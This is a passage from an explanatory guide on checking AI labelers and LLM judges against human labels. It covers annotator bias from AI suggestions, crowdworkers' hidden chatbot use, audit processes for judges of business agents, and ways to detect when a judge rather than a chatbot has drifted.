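Liu and colleagues also tried using a first batch of human labels to decide how to allocate the rest. Compared with relying on AI scores alone, this reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but helped in only one of eight tests on preferences. The margins of error for the question-answering systems were also too narrow, as the 95% intervals included the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. More precise scores for individual systems did not always make it easier to pick the best one. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional samples from each band and adding refinements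 only if evidence shows they help.

### Human labels have to be independent

The correction assumes that the human labels show what people think without the AI. Many companies instead have people review the AI's suggestions, which seems faster. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels by having 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quote for themes such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as choices already highlighted on the form.

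| New York quotes, GPT-4's suggestions | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels (text suggestions) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The annotators agreed with one another partly because they had all seen the same suggestions. A developer who saw only the right-hand column would probably miss this and conclude that the annotators were reliable and GPT-4 was accurate. The annotators also felt more confident but did no better on questions that checked their understanding. The suggestions didn't save time, although some of the delay may have come from an extra question about how helpful they were.

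The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the community. Without suggestions, the majority found only four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when GPT-4's suggestions were shown as text.

The crowdworkers may have been right to accept some of the suggestions. The experiment can't settle this because it had no better standard than the crowd's own labels. It also used older models, and experts might be harder to influence. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, they are no longer an independent check on the AI. In the example with 200 replies, people called 40 dismissive and the AI called 30 dismissive. If suggestions had led people to call only 32 dismissive, the correction would be one percentage point instead of five, and the developer would report 13% instead of 17%. The estimate would probably also look more precise, because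 people and the AI would disagree less often.

Dietz's blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that the problem gets worse if the developer gives people's corrections back to the AI judge as examples, because the judge has already influenced those corrections. It is safer for people to label first, as experts do in Dietz's nugget procedure. Their standards may still shift as they work, and having them relabel a few early cases at the end would show how much.

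### Annotators who use AI without saying so

Hiding the AI's suggestions doesn't help if annotators consult a chatbot themselves. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen answers produced by AI. The true number affected is probably higher, because some researchers may not have looked for such answers or recognised them. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to write text, and a later study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

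These figures are for written answers. Annotators who only click on a label may have less reason to use AI, but their use of it would be harder to detect. The researchers' most common clues were a writing style typical of AI and unusually fast work, and of these, only speed applies to clicks. Ordinary attention checks may not help either, because an AI model can pass them.

The effect on the correction could be large. Suppose a third of the annotators in the example copied their labels from a model that judges replies the same way the AI labeler does. The average difference between human and AI labels would fall from 5 points to about 3.3, and the problem would not be visible in the results.

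Researchers in the survey tried warnings, attention checks and blocking copy and paste, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough. For the small samples used to correct an AI labeler, it may be worth paying known annotators to work under supervision. A developer could also include some cases on which AI models make a distinctive mistake that people rarely make, and look more closely at any annotator who makes it repeatedly.

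### Checking a system in daily use

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta maintains AI judges for agents that serve businesses' customers. These conversations are hard to judge because the right answer depends on the business. "We ship to that address in three days" may be true for one shop and false for another. When a conversation goes badly, the judge also has to decide whether the agent failed or the business never supplied the information the agent needed.

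For each sampled conversation, the process is as follows:

1. The AI judge and a human reviewer label the conversation separately, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's label.
2. If they agree, their label stands.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.
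5. The team uses the disagreements to correct labels, clarify the guidelines or improve the judge.

Luo and Gao measure how well a judge detects a problem by subtracting its false alarm rate from the share of real problems it catches. They call the result the net detection rate. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags conversations at random scores 0. A judge with a low score understates improvement. For example, a judge that catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 15% of good conversations scores 0.55. If the true failure rate falls by 10 points, from 20% to 10%, the rate this judge reports falls by only 5.5 points, from 26% to 20.5%.

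| Audit | Failures by the agent | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, initial audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| AI judge, first follow-up | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| AI judge, second follow-up | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| AI judge, final audit | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The judges had been in use for over a year before their first audit. Measures of their individual parts had looked acceptable, but the judges detected the agent's failures no better than chance. This is strong evidence that a developer needs to audit the final verdict as well as each step leading to it.

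Combining people and the judge also seemed to work better than using either alone. The judge was right about whether one agent had completed the customer's task 75.6% of the time, the reviewers 67.9%, and the combined process 82.1%. For a second agent, the judge and the reviewers were each right 75.0% of the time, and the combined process 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error for these comparisons. Results improved between audits and then levelled off, but too many things changed at once to tell which changes caused the improvement.

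If the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, the process can catch it only if an audit happens to include that label. The stronger reviewer also sees the judge's reasoning before deciding and could be influenced by it, which the blind first label was meant to prevent. A developer could have this reviewer record a verdict before reading the reasoning.

### Combining escalated cases with a random audit

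When a system escalates doubtful cases to people, people also need to check a random sample of the cases it accepts, and the developer has to combine the two sets of human labels. Suppose the system escalates 3,500 of 10,000 replies, and reviewers find 900 of them dismissive. The AI labeler marks 10% of the other 6,500 as dismissive. People label a random 200 of those 6,500, and their rate of dismissive labels is four percentage points higher than the AI's on the same replies. The corrected share for the accepted replies is 14%, or 910 replies, which brings the total to 1,810, or about 18%. Pooling the human labels would give the escalated replies far too much weight, because they make up 3,500 of the 3,700 replies people labeled but only 35% of all replies.

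The rarer the errors a developer needs to find, the larger the audit has to be. If people check 100 accepted replies and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Finding none in 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. A random audit alone would have to be huge to find rare but very harmful errors, so the developer should also search for them deliberately and leave the cases found that way out of the estimate of the overall error rate.

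It also helps to mix the audited replies with the escalated ones and hide which are which, because reviewers who know the AI was confident about a reply may be quicker to approve it.

### Has the chatbot changed, or the judge?

Suppose the share of replies that the AI judge labels dismissive falls from 12% to 8% in a month. The chatbot may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient, perhaps because its provider updated the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which one changed. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of old replies. The current judge keeps scoring these replies alongside the new ones. A change in the chatbot can't affect the old replies, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

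Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. With 200 fixed items, one of them scored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on a collection of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on a collection of summaries. Detection typically took about 500 new items. With 50 fixed items, scored a quarter as often, the method detected the change in 7% of runs on each collection.

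A stricter judge can also make a healthy chatbot look worse. Li tested this by giving the original judge a harsher prompt. After an alarm about the chatbot, the system waited up to 300 items to see whether the fixed set would show a change in the judge. On the chatbot answers, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly identified the chatbot in the other ten. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, it was right every time.

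Developers also need to allow for how often they check the results, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. A common statistical test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's runs on chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. Li's method keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the developer checks, and it raised false alarms in about 3% of the runs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies the same principle to collecting human labels, so that a developer can check the corrected estimate as labels arrive and stop collecting them once it is precise enough.

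A fixed set eventually goes out of date. Users may come to find a phrase dismissive that they once found kind, or start making requests that nobody made when people labelled the set. If the judge has kept up with such a change, its scores will move away from the old labels and it will seem to have got worse. Luo and Gao therefore keep two kinds of reference set. They regularly renew one with recent cases that reviewers have settled, and use it to test both people and AI judges. They keep the other fixed, with labels that experts have agreed on, and use it to check each new version of the judge.

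When the developer replaces a fixed set, the same judge should score the old and new sets during the same week. Otherwise, a difference between the sets could look like a change in the judge. People should also relabel some of the old replies without seeing the earlier labels. If their verdicts have changed, the developer knows that the human standard has changed and that the judge may need new instructions.
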